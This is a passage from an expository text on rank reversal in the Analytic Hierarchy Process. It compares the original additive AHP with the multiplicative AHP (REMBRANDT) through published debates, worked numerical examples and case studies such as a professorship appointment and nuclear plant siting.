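Saaty and Vargas replied to Belton and Gear in 1984, defending rank reversal as legitimate. Saaty's *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* bases the defence on a distinction between comparing and rating. Comparing alternatives with one another makes the value of each depend on the number and quality of the others, so their order may change when the list changes. Rating them one at a time against a fixed standard treats them as independent, so their order should stay the same. Saaty thinks preserving the order is mainly a matter of fairness, as in admitting students or promoting soldiers, where the organisation does not control who applies.

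The standard example is a fashionable hat that loses its appeal when several copies are on sale. Saaty argues in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* that new alternatives can change the weights of existing criteria in this way without adding a criterion. Saaty and colleagues also say that rank "can and should reverse" in some situations that don't involve copies.

The original AHP makes this adjustment in every decision, whether or not scarcity matters, so the fact that people's preferences sometimes change this way does not justify the formula. Kang and Stam, in *PAHAP*, describe two job applicants with equally good computer skills. The method splits the weight of that criterion between them, although one applicant's skill does not make the other less useful. The adjustment also affects alternatives it should not. Copying B reduces the influence of criterion 1 for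 every alternative, so a quite different hat that is strong under that criterion would lose ground too.

A buyer who cares about scarcity could make it a criterion. Saaty rejects this because it would make the alternatives depend on one another, an odd objection given that he already considers compared alternatives dependent. The buyer could also revise the judgements when a copy appears, and either method can use the revised judgements. The weighted product therefore prevents the order from changing only when the buyer's judgements and criterion weights stay the same.

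### Dyer's objection

Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas objected that the example depends on an exact copy. James Dyer replied in 1990 with a near copy that scores 8, 1 and 8, slightly worse than B under two criteria and equal under the other. The original AHP then gives A 0.370, B 0.301 and the newcomer 0.271, so the reversal remains. The near copy is the better test of independence from irrelevant alternatives. In *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, Zalkind (2008) counts a newcomer as irrelevant if the person likes it less than both of the alternatives being compared. The near copy meets this definition, but an exact copy of B does not because it ties with B. Removing near copies before the analysis would not prevent all reversals, because Dyer also found some without any near copies.

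In 2025 Peng, Liu and Wu objected that the ratio of 9 to 8 between B and A under criterion 3 is not on Saaty's scale. They round it to 1, so that A and B tie before the copy is added and the copy only breaks the tie. This defence fails because Saaty allows decimals for items that are close together. Even with their rounding, adding a copy of B moves B from a tie with A to a place behind it.

Dyer saw rank reversal as only a symptom of a wider fault, that rankings are arbitrary when criterion weights are set independently of the alternatives. Saaty replied that a method is not arbitrary just because it departs from the axioms of utility theory. That is a fair point, but Dyer's criticism is about what a criterion weight means and does not depend on those axioms. He makes the same criticism of rating alternatives one at a time, which never reverses their order. By the same reasoning, a stable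 order in the multiplicative AHP is not evidence that its criterion weights are sound.

Dyer's remedy was to measure the scores and criterion weights over the same range of performance, as utility theory does. Kang and Stam report the objection that this discards the ratios the AHP is built on.

### Distributive and ideal modes

Part of the dispute concerns two ways of scaling scores, both available in Expert Choice, a program for the AHP. In *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty (2003) calls the usual method, dividing by the total, the *distributive mode*. In the *ideal mode*, the best alternative scores 1. Kang and Stam explain that the distributive mode is meant for closed systems with scarce resources and the ideal mode for open systems in which scarcity is not a factor.

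Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the largest score under each criterion. Adding the copy D then leaves the order unchanged, because D does not exceed the existing maximum under any criterion. But a new alternative that sets a new maximum can still reverse the order, as E does if it scores 18, 1 and 1.

| Ideal mode | A, B and C only | With D | With E, new maximum | With E, old maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
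| A | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.537 | 0.704 |
| C | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Newcomer | | 0.704 | 0.407 | 0.741 |

Adding E doubles the maximum under criterion 1 and so halves the other alternatives' scores there. B loses much more than A, so A moves into first place, although E comes only third. E is 18 times as good as A under that criterion, which exceeds the limit of 9 on Saaty's scale, but smaller ratios can have the same effect. For example, A could score 1, 4 and 8 under three criteria, B could score 4, 1 and 9, and C could score 1 throughout. Adding an alternative that scores 8, 1 and 1 then also moves A ahead of B, and no ratio exceeds 9.

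Vargas argued in 1997 that the ideal mode already solves the problem the multiplicative AHP was meant to solve. That is true only if the analyst also follows Saaty's rule for adding alternatives. Under this rule, the analyst keeps the original best alternative under each criterion as the standard, compares a new alternative only with that standard, and lets the new alternative's score exceed 1. The old alternatives then keep their scores, as in the last column.

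The drawback is that the result depends on the order in which alternatives are added. E wins if it is added later, but if it is included from the start, A wins and E comes third, even though the judgements and criterion weights are the same. The weighted product ranks B first, A second and E third in both cases.

### Adjusting the criterion weights

Belton and Gear replied to their critics in 1985 that the criterion weights must change along with the scaling. Each weight multiplied by an old alternative's score should stay the same when a new alternative is added. Since adding E halves the old scores under criterion 1, the weight of that criterion has to double relative to the others, and B then stays ahead of A.

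Bertram Schoner and William Wedley developed a similar repair for the distributive mode in 1989, the *referenced AHP*. In Belton and Gear's example, the equal weights refer to column totals of 11, 11 and 18. The copy raises the totals to 20, 12 and 27, so each criterion weight has to grow in the same proportion:

$$c_i'\propto c_i\,\frac{T_i'}{T_i}.$$

After normalisation, the new weights are 0.412, 0.247 and 0.340. The scores are 0.307 for A and 0.320 for B, in the same ratio as before the copy was added.

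Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, compare three versions of this idea on a problem with two alternatives, which score 0.477 and 0.523. A third alternative arrives, and the usual procedure gives 0.346, 0.321 and 0.333, reversing the first two. The analyst can

- leave the old scores alone and let the total exceed 1;
- normalise the scores again and adjust the criterion weights;
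- choose a *linking pin* under each criterion, an alternative whose score is always 1, and let the weights refer to those alternatives.

All three keep the second alternative 1.096 times as good as the first. They also rank the new alternative first, with a normalised score of 0.406, whereas the usual procedure ranks it second. The repair can therefore change which alternative is chosen, as well as the order of the old ones. Wang and Elhag, in *An approach to avoiding rank reversal in AHP*, likewise attribute the reversal to changes in the single-criterion scores and keep those scores unchanged.

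Peng and his colleagues claim that Belton and Gear's repair still fails, because the result depends on which alternative enters first. In their example, A's score is 63/67 of B's if A enters first, and 28/18 of B's if B does. But they start both runs with a single alternative and equal criterion weights, which means that the first alternative's merits under the three criteria are worth the same. A and B have different strengths, so the two runs describe different preferences and can reasonably give different rankings.

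The repair in the example requires someone to know what the first set of weights referred to. If the person answered a vague question about importance, adjusting the weights preserves a ranking that may have had no clear basis. Kang and Stam add that questions about specific totals or linking alternatives are harder to understand. The repair also conflicts with Saaty's axiom that the importance of criteria does not depend on the alternatives below them, though Wedley and Wijnmalen doubt that such independence ever occurs.

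### Ratios instead of normalised scores

Barzilai and Golany (1991), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, attribute rank reversals to normalisation itself. They conclude that no normalisation can prevent reversals under a weighted sum, because any normalisation adjusts each score according to the size of the others. This is slightly too strong, since adding an alternative cannot cause a reversal when scores are divided by those of one fixed alternative, as with a linking pin, and that alternative stays on the list.

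Their solution is to make the ratios between alternatives the output of the method. They then require two things of any rule for combining criteria:

1. Dropping an alternative before combining the matrices gives the same ratios as dropping it afterwards.
2. Consistent matrices produce a consistent combined matrix.

Averaging the ratios arithmetically meets the first requirement but not the second, as the car buyer's two matrices show. The weighted geometric mean meets both, as well as a third requirement that the order of calculation should not matter. *AHP rank reversal, normalization and aggregation rules* (1994) presents this result.

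The first requirement almost amounts to a ban on rank reversal, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that reversals can be legitimate. But together the two requirements say more than that. By the first, the combined ratio of two alternatives can depend only on their ratios $x_1,\dots,x_m$ under the $m$ criteria. If the same function $f$ applies to every pair, the second requires

$$f(x_1y_1,\dots,x_my_m)=f(x_1,\dots,x_m)\,f(y_1,\dots,y_m),$$

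and the only increasing solutions are products of powers, $x_1^{c_1}\cdots x_m^{c_m}$. Anyone who rejects the weighted product must therefore let other alternatives influence a pair or accept combined ratios that contradict one another.

### Comparing the alternatives two at a time

Evangelos Triantaphyllou's cases from 2001 illustrate that choice. He split a decision into pairs, applied the original AHP to each pair, and compared the results with the ranking of the full set. In Wu and Cui's example, the criteria have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the three alternatives score (8, 2, 2), (4, 1, 4) and (4, 8, 1). When the method compares two alternatives at a time, the third beats the first and the first beats the second. When it ranks all three together, the second scores 0.315 and moves ahead of the first, which scores 0.287.

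In the other case, the pairwise results contradict one another. With criterion weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and alternatives scoring (8, 2, 1), (8, 1, 8) and (4, 8, 2), the first alternative beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The margins are only 1 to 3 percentage points, but no ranking is consistent with all three results.

Triantaphyllou recommended the multiplicative AHP, which avoids both problems because the ratio between two alternatives' scores stays the same whatever other alternatives are in the set. For those who prefer an additive method, he suggested comparing the alternatives two at a time and building the ranking from the results. Wu and Cui's second example shows that this may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. A cycle doesn't help much when someone has to buy one car, but Wu and Cui note that cycles can make sense in predicting football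 results, where each team may have an opponent it cannot beat.

Kang and Stam's own method, PAHAP, also starts with separate pairs. For each pair, it calculates the share each alternative would receive if only those two existed. It then collects the shares in a matrix and derives the final ratings from it. PAHAP prevents reversals only if the judgements meet certain consistency conditions.

Aires and Ferreira list a further test associated with Triantaphyllou, in which the analyst replaces a losing alternative with a worse one and checks whether the winner changes. The original AHP can fail this test on Belton and Gear's data. If C's score under criterion 2 falls from 1 to 0.2, A scores 0.4726 and B 0.4721, so A replaces B as the winner. This requires A to be 45 times as good as C under criterion 2, which is far beyond Saaty's scale. In the weighted product, C's score has no effect on A and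 B.

### When the multiplicative AHP reverses an order

The weighted product preserves the final order only while the ratios under each criterion stay fixed. *Resolving Rank Reversal in Consistent and Independent AHP Models* (Zhü, Cooper and Yáng, 2014) therefore limits its proof to consistent judgements and independent elements. When judgements are inconsistent, the comparisons added with a new alternative can change the weights of the existing ones.

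Suppose that, under a single criterion, a person judges A to be one step of the gradation index better than B. With only these two alternatives, A's score is twice B's. The person then adds C and judges it equal to A but three steps worse than B. The average number of steps in each row is 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and −1 for C, so the geometric means are $2^{1/3}$, $2^{2/3}$ and $2^{-1}$. B's score is now 1.26 times A's, although the person still judges A to be better than B.

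If $m$ newcomers arrive, A's average lead over B becomes

$$\frac{2\delta_{AB}+\sum_{k}(\delta_{Ak}-\delta_{Bk})}{m+2},$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is the judged lead of $j$ over $k$ in steps and the sum runs over the newcomers. Comparisons among the newcomers themselves do not appear in the formula. Csató calls this property *independence of irrelevant comparisons*. But the comparisons of newcomers with A and B do matter, and they can outweigh the direct judgement.

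The judgments in the example with C are very inconsistent. The comparisons of A with B and B with C imply a four-step gap between A and C, but the direct comparison gives zero. The geometric consistency index is 2.56, about eight times the limit. With one added alternative, whole-number answers and a progression factor of 2, a rank reversal always requires a contradiction at least this large.

When several alternatives are added, much milder contradictions can reverse the order. Suppose that C, D and E are added, all judged equal to one another and to A, and one step worse than B. The row averages are then 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B overtakes A. The index is only 0.19, below the limit of 0.37 for five alternatives, so the answers would pass a consistency test. A user of REMBRANDT could easily give such answers, since one step only means hesitation between "equal" and "somewhat better".

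Tomashevskii argues that geometric means, like the eigenvector, reverse an order only when the margins of error are too wide to support any order. This is true of both examples once the new alternatives are added. In the second, each score has a margin of error of a factor of about 1.6, while B leads by a factor of only 1.15. However, the margins of error can't be used to predict the reversals before the additions, because a single comparison between two alternatives leaves no error to measure.

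The analyst could instead freeze the old weights. Furtado and Johnson show that if the old weights are efficient, the enlarged set is efficient too as long as the new alternative's weight lies between the lowest and highest values implied by its comparisons with the old alternatives. In the example with C, A and B keep weights of 2 and 1. C's comparison with A implies a weight of 2 and its comparison with B implies 1/8, so any weight between these gives an efficient set. Freezing the weights keeps A ahead of B, but it ignores what the new comparisons imply about A and B, and the result again depends on the order in which the alternatives were added.

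The 2025 article on when reversals are impossible reports three causes identified by Tu and Wu, which are intransitive preferences, the method of deriving weights, and the rule for combining criteria. Replacing the sum with a product removes only the third. Geometric means can reverse an order even when preferences are transitive. If A is one step better than both B and C, and B is five steps better than C, the preferences rank A first, B second and C third, but B has a larger geometric mean than A.

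### Removing a criterion on which all alternatives tie

J. S. Finan and W. J. Hurley showed in 2002 that deleting a criterion under which every alternative scores the same is safe when there is a single level of criteria, but not when the hierarchy has sub-criteria. On a single level, such a criterion adds the same amount to every weighted sum and cancels from the ratio of any two weighted products, so neither deleting it nor scaling up the remaining weights to add up to 1 changes the order of the alternatives.

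Wedley and Wijnmalen reproduce Finan and Hurley's counterexample, in which two main criteria have weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The first has three sub-criteria, which divide its weight in the proportions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second has two equally important ones.

| | Sub-criterion 1a | 1b | 1c | 2a | 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weight | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| First alternative | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
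| Second alternative | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Overall weight after deleting 1a | | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The second alternative leads by 0.523 to 0.477. If the analyst deletes sub-criterion 1a and rescales the weights of the first main criterion's remaining sub-criteria to sum to 1, the first alternative leads by 0.51 to 0.49. The rescaling shifts all of 1a's weight to 1b and 1c, which together favour the first alternative.

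With the same numbers, the weighted product also reverses the order, making the first alternative 0.89 times as good as the second before the deletion and 1.05 times as good afterwards. The first alternative's logarithmic lead on 1b and 1c together equals its deficit on 2a and 2b, so the order depends only on which pair of sub-criteria has the greater weight. The deletion raises the weights of 1b and 1c from 0.11 each to 0.275 each.

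The remedy is to reduce the weight of the first main criterion to 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, since only two fifths of it remains. The second alternative then keeps its lead, by 0.534 to 0.466 after normalisation. Aires and Ferreira report that Matthew Liberatore and Robert Nydick, and later Saaty and Vargas, also recommended revising the weights after such a deletion. Wedley and Wijnmalen prefer not to delete the criterion. Even with the adjusted weight, deleting it raises the second alternative's advantage under the weighted sum from a factor of 1.096 to 1.147, which would distort a budget divided in proportion to the scores. Users who follow Lootsma's restriction to one level of criteria avoid this kind of reversal.

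## Running both methods on the same problem

Belton and Gear designed their example to expose a reversal, so it cannot show how often the two methods disagree in practice. Several researchers have run them on real decisions, using the same verbal answers for both methods. In most of these cases the methods choose the same winner, though they often differ further down the ranking.

### Choosing a professor

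Lootsma later reworked his 1980 professorship case, with its three candidates and seven criteria, using the multiplicative AHP. The nomination committee agreed on every grade. These are its answers on didactic capability, as gradation indices:

| Didactic capability | A | B | C | Average | exp(0.7 × average) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0.25 | 4.7% |
| **B** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.06 | 76.5% |
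| **C** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 18.9% |

Lootsma rounds the natural scale's γ to 0.7. Dividing each of the three numbers in the sixth column by their sum, 5.30, gives the scores.

The committee compared the seven criteria in the same way. For these Lootsma uses γ = 0.35, which is the √2 scale.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
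| 1 Didactic capability | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −1.00 | 9.3% |
| 2 Mathematical creativity | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.86 | 17.7% |
| 3 Creativity in applications | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 18.6% |
| 4 Administrative capability | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −1.57 | 7.6% |
| 5 Knowledge of methods | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.00 | 9.3% |
| 6 Experience in practice | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.14 | 12.5% |
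| 7 Human maturity | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.86 | 25.1% |

The next table gives the candidates' scores under every criterion, together with A's lead over each rival in steps of the gradation index.

| Criterion | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didactic capability | 4.7 | 76.5 | 18.9 | −4 | −2 |
| Mathematical creativity | 24.9 | 24.9 | 50.2 | 0 | −1 |
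| Creativity in applications | 44.5 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Administrative capability | 67.0 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of methods | 28.5 | 57.4 | 14.1 | −1 | 1 |
| Experience in practice | 67.0 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Human maturity | 40.1 | 40.1 | 19.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Final** | **39.0** | **31.3** | **29.7** | **0.31** | **0.38** |

A's overall lead over B is the weighted average of the leads in that column, which is 0.31 steps. This makes A's final score about a quarter higher than B's.

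Lootsma reports that the original AHP, run in Expert Choice, gave 36.7, 31.9 and 31.3. The order is the same, but A's lead over B shrinks from 7.7 to 4.8 percentage points. Coding the committee's answers in the usual way on Saaty's scale (2 for one step, 3 for two and 5 for four) gives 38.4, 31.2 and 30.4 instead, so the input to Expert Choice may have differed somewhat from the published answers.

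Lootsma expects such close results in general, because the AHP is not very sensitive to the scale and the weighted sum is a first-order approximation to the weighted product. That approximation is poor when scores are as far apart as 4.7 and 76.5, but the error is limited here because didactic capability carries only about 9% of the weight. A also leads B by two steps on three other criteria, which together carry almost 39%, so any reasonable numerical coding of the verbal judgments puts A ahead of B.

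The agreement about second place is much weaker. B leads C by only 0.07 of a step, far less than any difference the committee could express. With Saaty's scale and a weighted product, B and C nearly tie, at 30.5 and 30.6. The case also doesn't test the eigenvector against the geometric mean for the candidates' scores, because the two always give the same result for three alternatives. They can differ for the seven criteria, but on Saaty's scale each criterion weight changes by less than half a percentage point.

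### Nine sites for a nuclear power plant

In 1977 Keeney and Nair published an evaluation of nine possible sites for a nuclear power plant in the north-west of the United States. They calculated each site's expected utility from six criteria: the number of people affected, the loss of river salmon, the biological impact, the socio-economic impact, the length of the power lines and the extra cost.

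Lootsma converted the same impacts into grades from 4 to 10 and combined them with REMBRANDT's direct-rating method, SMART. For an impact $x$ on a range from 0 to $R$, the grade is

$$10-\log_2\left(\frac{64\,x}{R}\right),$$

rounded to the nearest half. At site 1 the plant would affect 57 people on a range up to 200, which gives 5.81 and rounds to 6. The multiplicative scores follow from these grades, so nobody compared the sites in pairs.

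| Rank | Expected utility | REMBRANDT (multiplicative score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site 3 (0.926) | Site 2 (21.1) |
| 2 | Site 2 (0.920) | Site 3 (13.7) |
| 3 | Site 1 (0.885) | Site 1 (13.7) |
| 4 | Site 4 (0.883) | Site 4 (10.7) |
| 5 | Site 8 (0.872) | Site 9 (10.5) |
| 6 | Site 9 (0.871) | Site 8 (10.1) |
| 7 | Site 7 (0.862) | Site 7 (9.3) |
| 8 | Site 5 (0.813) | Site 6 (5.9) |
| 9 | Site 6 (0.804) | Site 5 (5.0) |

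The rankings order three pairs of neighbours differently, and in each pair the expected utilities are less than 0.01 apart. Lootsma calls the similarity encouraging, because his procedure did not require decision makers to help construct utility functions.

The comparison between sites 2 and 3 matters most to anyone choosing a site. REMBRANDT puts site 2 ahead by 0.62 of a grade, of which 0.50 comes from cost. Site 3 is better only on the number of people affected, by half a grade. That criterion would need about two thirds of the total weight, instead of 24%, to move site 3 into first place. REMBRANDT's choice of site 2 is therefore robust to changes in its weights, but expected utility ranks site 3 very slightly higher.

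The overall agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide, because both rankings use the same impact figures, ranges and order of importance for the criteria. Agreement makes it less likely that the ranking depends on a quirk of one formula or a slip in one calculation. It doesn't protect against a bad estimate of the salmon losses or a missing criterion, which would affect both rankings.

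A second comparison used ELECTRE III, a French method that produces a ranking but no scores. It tests whether one alternative is at least as good as another on enough of the important criteria, and uses thresholds to classify a difference as indifference, weak preference, strict preference or a veto. H. Schuyt of Delft ran both programs on the nuclear sites with 9 variations of the ranges and 18 variations of the criterion weights, for a total of 162 combinations.

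In these runs, both programs tended to rank site 2 first and sites 6 and 5 last. REMBRANDT usually ranked site 3 second, whereas ELECTRE III had sites 8 and 9 tied for second, ahead of site 3. Lootsma considers REMBRANDT more informative because five of the nine sites each held one position in more than half of the runs. But a decisive ranking can be wrong, and ELECTRE III is designed to leave alternatives tied when the evidence does not separate them.

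Schuyt also took the thresholds for ELECTRE III from Lootsma's scale, with weak preference starting at a difference of one grade and strict preference at three. When Roy and Bouyssou chose the thresholds themselves, ELECTRE ranked sites 3, 4 and 8 joint first. The agreement on site 2 is therefore partly due to the shared scale. Lootsma leaves open whether the AHP and ELECTRE add enough to simple grading to justify their more complicated questions.

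### Transport projects in Denmark

At the Technical University of Denmark, Barfod and Leleur use REMBRANDT to combine cost-benefit results with criteria that are hard to express in money. In their appraisal of the link between Elsinore and Helsingborg, decision makers made the comparisons at a decision conference. The bridge for road traffic alone would cost 6 billion Danish kroner and return 3.09 kroner for each krone spent. The bridge for road and rail would cost 11.5 billion and return 2.72. Both methods still rank the road and rail bridge first, mainly because of its effects on the regional economy and the transport network.

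Barfod and Leleur also give scores from both methods for three other decisions. The table lists each decision's alternatives in the original AHP's order.

| Decision | Original AHP | REMBRANDT | Change of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsinore–Helsingborg link | 0.38, 0.36, 0.15, 0.11 | 0.47, 0.40, 0.12, 0.01 | None |
| Railway line | 0.29, 0.28, 0.26, 0.17 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.17, 0.11 | None |
| Another fixed link | 0.44, 0.23, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.69, 0.15, 0.07, 0.09 | Third and fourth |
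| Bicycle projects | 0.38, 0.21, 0.19, 0.16, 0.06 | 0.45, 0.18, 0.19, 0.14, 0.04 | Second and third |

Both methods rank the same alternative first in all four decisions, and they order only 2 of the 28 pairs of alternatives differently. Barfod and Leleur conclude that the choice of method makes little difference in practice. This is reasonable for a planner who wants one winner, but less so for one who can fund two bicycle projects. The scores also differ far more than the rankings. In the third decision, dividing a budget in proportion to the scores would give the leading alternative 44% under one method and 69% under the other.

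The scores for the bicycle projects are close partly because the group, made up of government officers dealing with a politically sensitive question, used only the lower grades. With such small ratios, the two scales and the two rules for combining scores cannot give very different results.

The two methods can also give the same ranking because their differences in scale and aggregation offset each other. In the Elsinore case, both rank the passenger tunnel above the goods tunnel. But if REMBRANDT's scores and criterion weights are combined by adding instead of multiplying, the goods tunnel leads by 0.12 to 0.08. The goods tunnel does very well for the towns and very badly on most other criteria, and adding penalizes those low scores less than multiplying does. Saaty's shorter scale reduces the goods tunnel's one large advantage, so the passenger tunnel leads again even when the scores are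 added.

### Which part of the method makes the difference

REMBRANDT and the conventional AHP usually rank the same option first, but they did not in the textbook decision studied by Olson and colleagues. REMBRANDT ranked a different book first from the conventional AHP, but the same book as a version of the AHP that combined scores by geometric means. Changing the rule for combining scores was therefore enough to change the recommendation, without any change of scale. One decision cannot show that this is typical, but including the modified AHP isolated the effect of the combining rule, which comparing only REMBRANDT and the conventional AHP would not have done.

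Modiri, Aryanezhad and Maleki (2010), in *A Comparison of the REMBRANDT System with a New Approach in AHP*, rank nine alternatives under three criteria and then add a tenth, D. They first apply Wang and Elhag's repair, which is meant to preserve the original order when an alternative is added. The order of H and G still reverses: H scores 0.145 and G 0.121 before D is added, but H scores 0.135 and G 0.136 afterwards. REMBRANDT ranks G above H both times, with scores of 1.61 and 1.23 before D is added and 1.45 and 1.12 afterwards.

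Recalculation shows that the reported reversal came from a change in normalisation, not from adding D. Combining the published single-criterion scores in the usual way gives G and H 0.136 each before D is added. The published figures of 0.121 and 0.145 can be reproduced only with the ideal mode, which was not used for the figures after D was added.

Their REMBRANDT calculation also contains an error. For the criteria, they used Saaty's ratios of 2 and 3 in the exponent instead of the gradation indices 1 and 2, and made the same mistake with the reciprocals. With the correct indices, the criterion weights are 0.453, 0.227 and 0.320 instead of 0.423, 0.261 and 0.316, and the alternatives in fourth and fifth place swap. Anyone comparing the two methods should rule out such errors before attributing a difference in their results to the theory.

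With all ten alternatives, the best is 7.76 times as good as the worst in REMBRANDT, compared with about 4.2 times in the versions on Saaty's scale. Modiri and colleagues attribute the larger gap to REMBRANDT's longer scale.

Maleki and Saadat (2013), in *Comparison of failure mode and effects analysis by using AHP vs. REMBRANDT*, apply both methods to an engineering technique that ranks the ways something can fail by their frequency, severity and ease of detection. They find a rank reversal with the AHP but not with REMBRANDT. A stable order is attractive here because engineers remove failures from the list as they fix them, and a repair to one part is a poor reason to reorder the remaining risks.

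Real cases are too few to show how often the methods disagree. The simulations in *On multiplicative priority rating methods for the AHP* cover several types of preference structure, which matters because a single overall rate of disagreement would mainly reflect the mix of problems simulated. Ishizaka and colleagues, for instance, studied only choices between two specialists and a compromise. Their counts on Saaty's scale imply that the sum and the product give different winners in at least 38% of those cases, whereas the winner never changed in the Danish decisions.

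### Asking people which result they accept

Agreement with another formula matters less if people can say which result fits their own views. In *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making* (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Denmark asked whether people generally find the original AHP's results more acceptable than those of the multiplicative AHP. They also proposed a revised scale parameter for the multiplicative version and showed participants the results. They conclude that the revised version is worth using in practice and can replace the original AHP among people who are used to it.

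This is closer to what a decision maker needs than a comparison of two programs, but acceptance is a limited standard because people may prefer scores that are neither very close together nor very far apart, whether or not the ranking is sound. By Lootsma's theorem, if the new parameter applies to the alternatives, it can change only the gaps between their scores, not their order, so someone who rejects the order would also reject it under the revised version. A stricter test would be to have people rank the alternatives before they see any results, and then count how many pairs each method orders differently from their ranking.

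### Checks on a finished analysis

Anyone with the comparison matrices and a spreadsheet can test a ranking in an afternoon. The table lists five checks and what a failure means under each method.

| Check | Failure in the original AHP | Failure in the multiplicative AHP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the triad with the largest mismatch | The answers conflict, or the scale's limit of 9 prevented a consistent answer | The answers conflict, or the person's words do not add up as the gradation index assumes |
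| Change the numbers behind the words | The ranking depends on a coding that nobody can justify exactly | If only γ for the alternatives changed, the calculation contains an error |
| Swap the sum and the product | The winner may owe its place to one very high score | The winner may owe its place to the lack of a very low score |
| Remove each losing alternative | The column totals have shifted the influence of the criteria, even if all answers are consistent | Answers about the removed alternative contradict the others |
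| Vary the criterion weights | The question about importance was too vague to settle the choice | The same, and a trade-off question can help to settle it |

In the professorship case, all seven matrices for the candidates are perfectly consistent on Lootsma's scale, so only the criteria need attention. The committee judged mathematical creativity to be definitely more important than administrative capability, but judged both to be exactly as important as experience in practice. The mismatch is four steps, or a factor of 4. This triad alone has a geometric consistency index of 0.64, about twice the limit for three items, although the index for the whole matrix is only 0.13. A reviewer should ask the committee to reconsider the three judgments, though here the final order stays the same whichever one the committee changes to remove the contradiction.

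Changing γ for the candidates should never change their order, and here it does not. If it did, the likely cause would be a weighted sum somewhere in the spreadsheet or criterion weights that changed along with γ. For the original AHP, the corresponding check is to replace 3, 5, 7 and 9 with the numbers of another scale, such as the balanced scale, and recalculate everything. The simulations by Calvo and Mazurek showed that passing the consistency test is no substitute for this check.

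Switching the rule to a sum while keeping the scores on the natural scale gives final scores of 39.3, 32.2 and 28.5. The order stays the same, but B's lead over C more than doubles because B's 76.5% on didactic capability counts in full in a sum. If the order had changed, the next step would have been to ask the committee whether outstanding teaching can make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

Removing an alternative means deleting its row and column from every matrix and deriving the scores again. Dropping B or C leaves A in first place under both methods. Removing A instead shows how B and C would rank if A declined the post. The multiplicative AHP still puts B ahead of C by the same 0.07 of a step, and the original AHP, on Saaty's scale, gives B 50.2% and C 49.8%. A committee should treat the two candidates as tied and look for another reason to choose between them.

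B draws level with A if the weight of didactic capability rises from 9% to 16% and the other weights fall in proportion. This change is slightly less than two steps on the √2 scale, where two steps separate "equally important" from "somewhat more important". Second place is even more sensitive, since C overtakes B if the progression factor for criteria is 2 instead of √2. The committee could decide between A and B by asking whether it would prefer a much better teacher to someone with much more experience in practice, if the two candidates were equal in every other respect.
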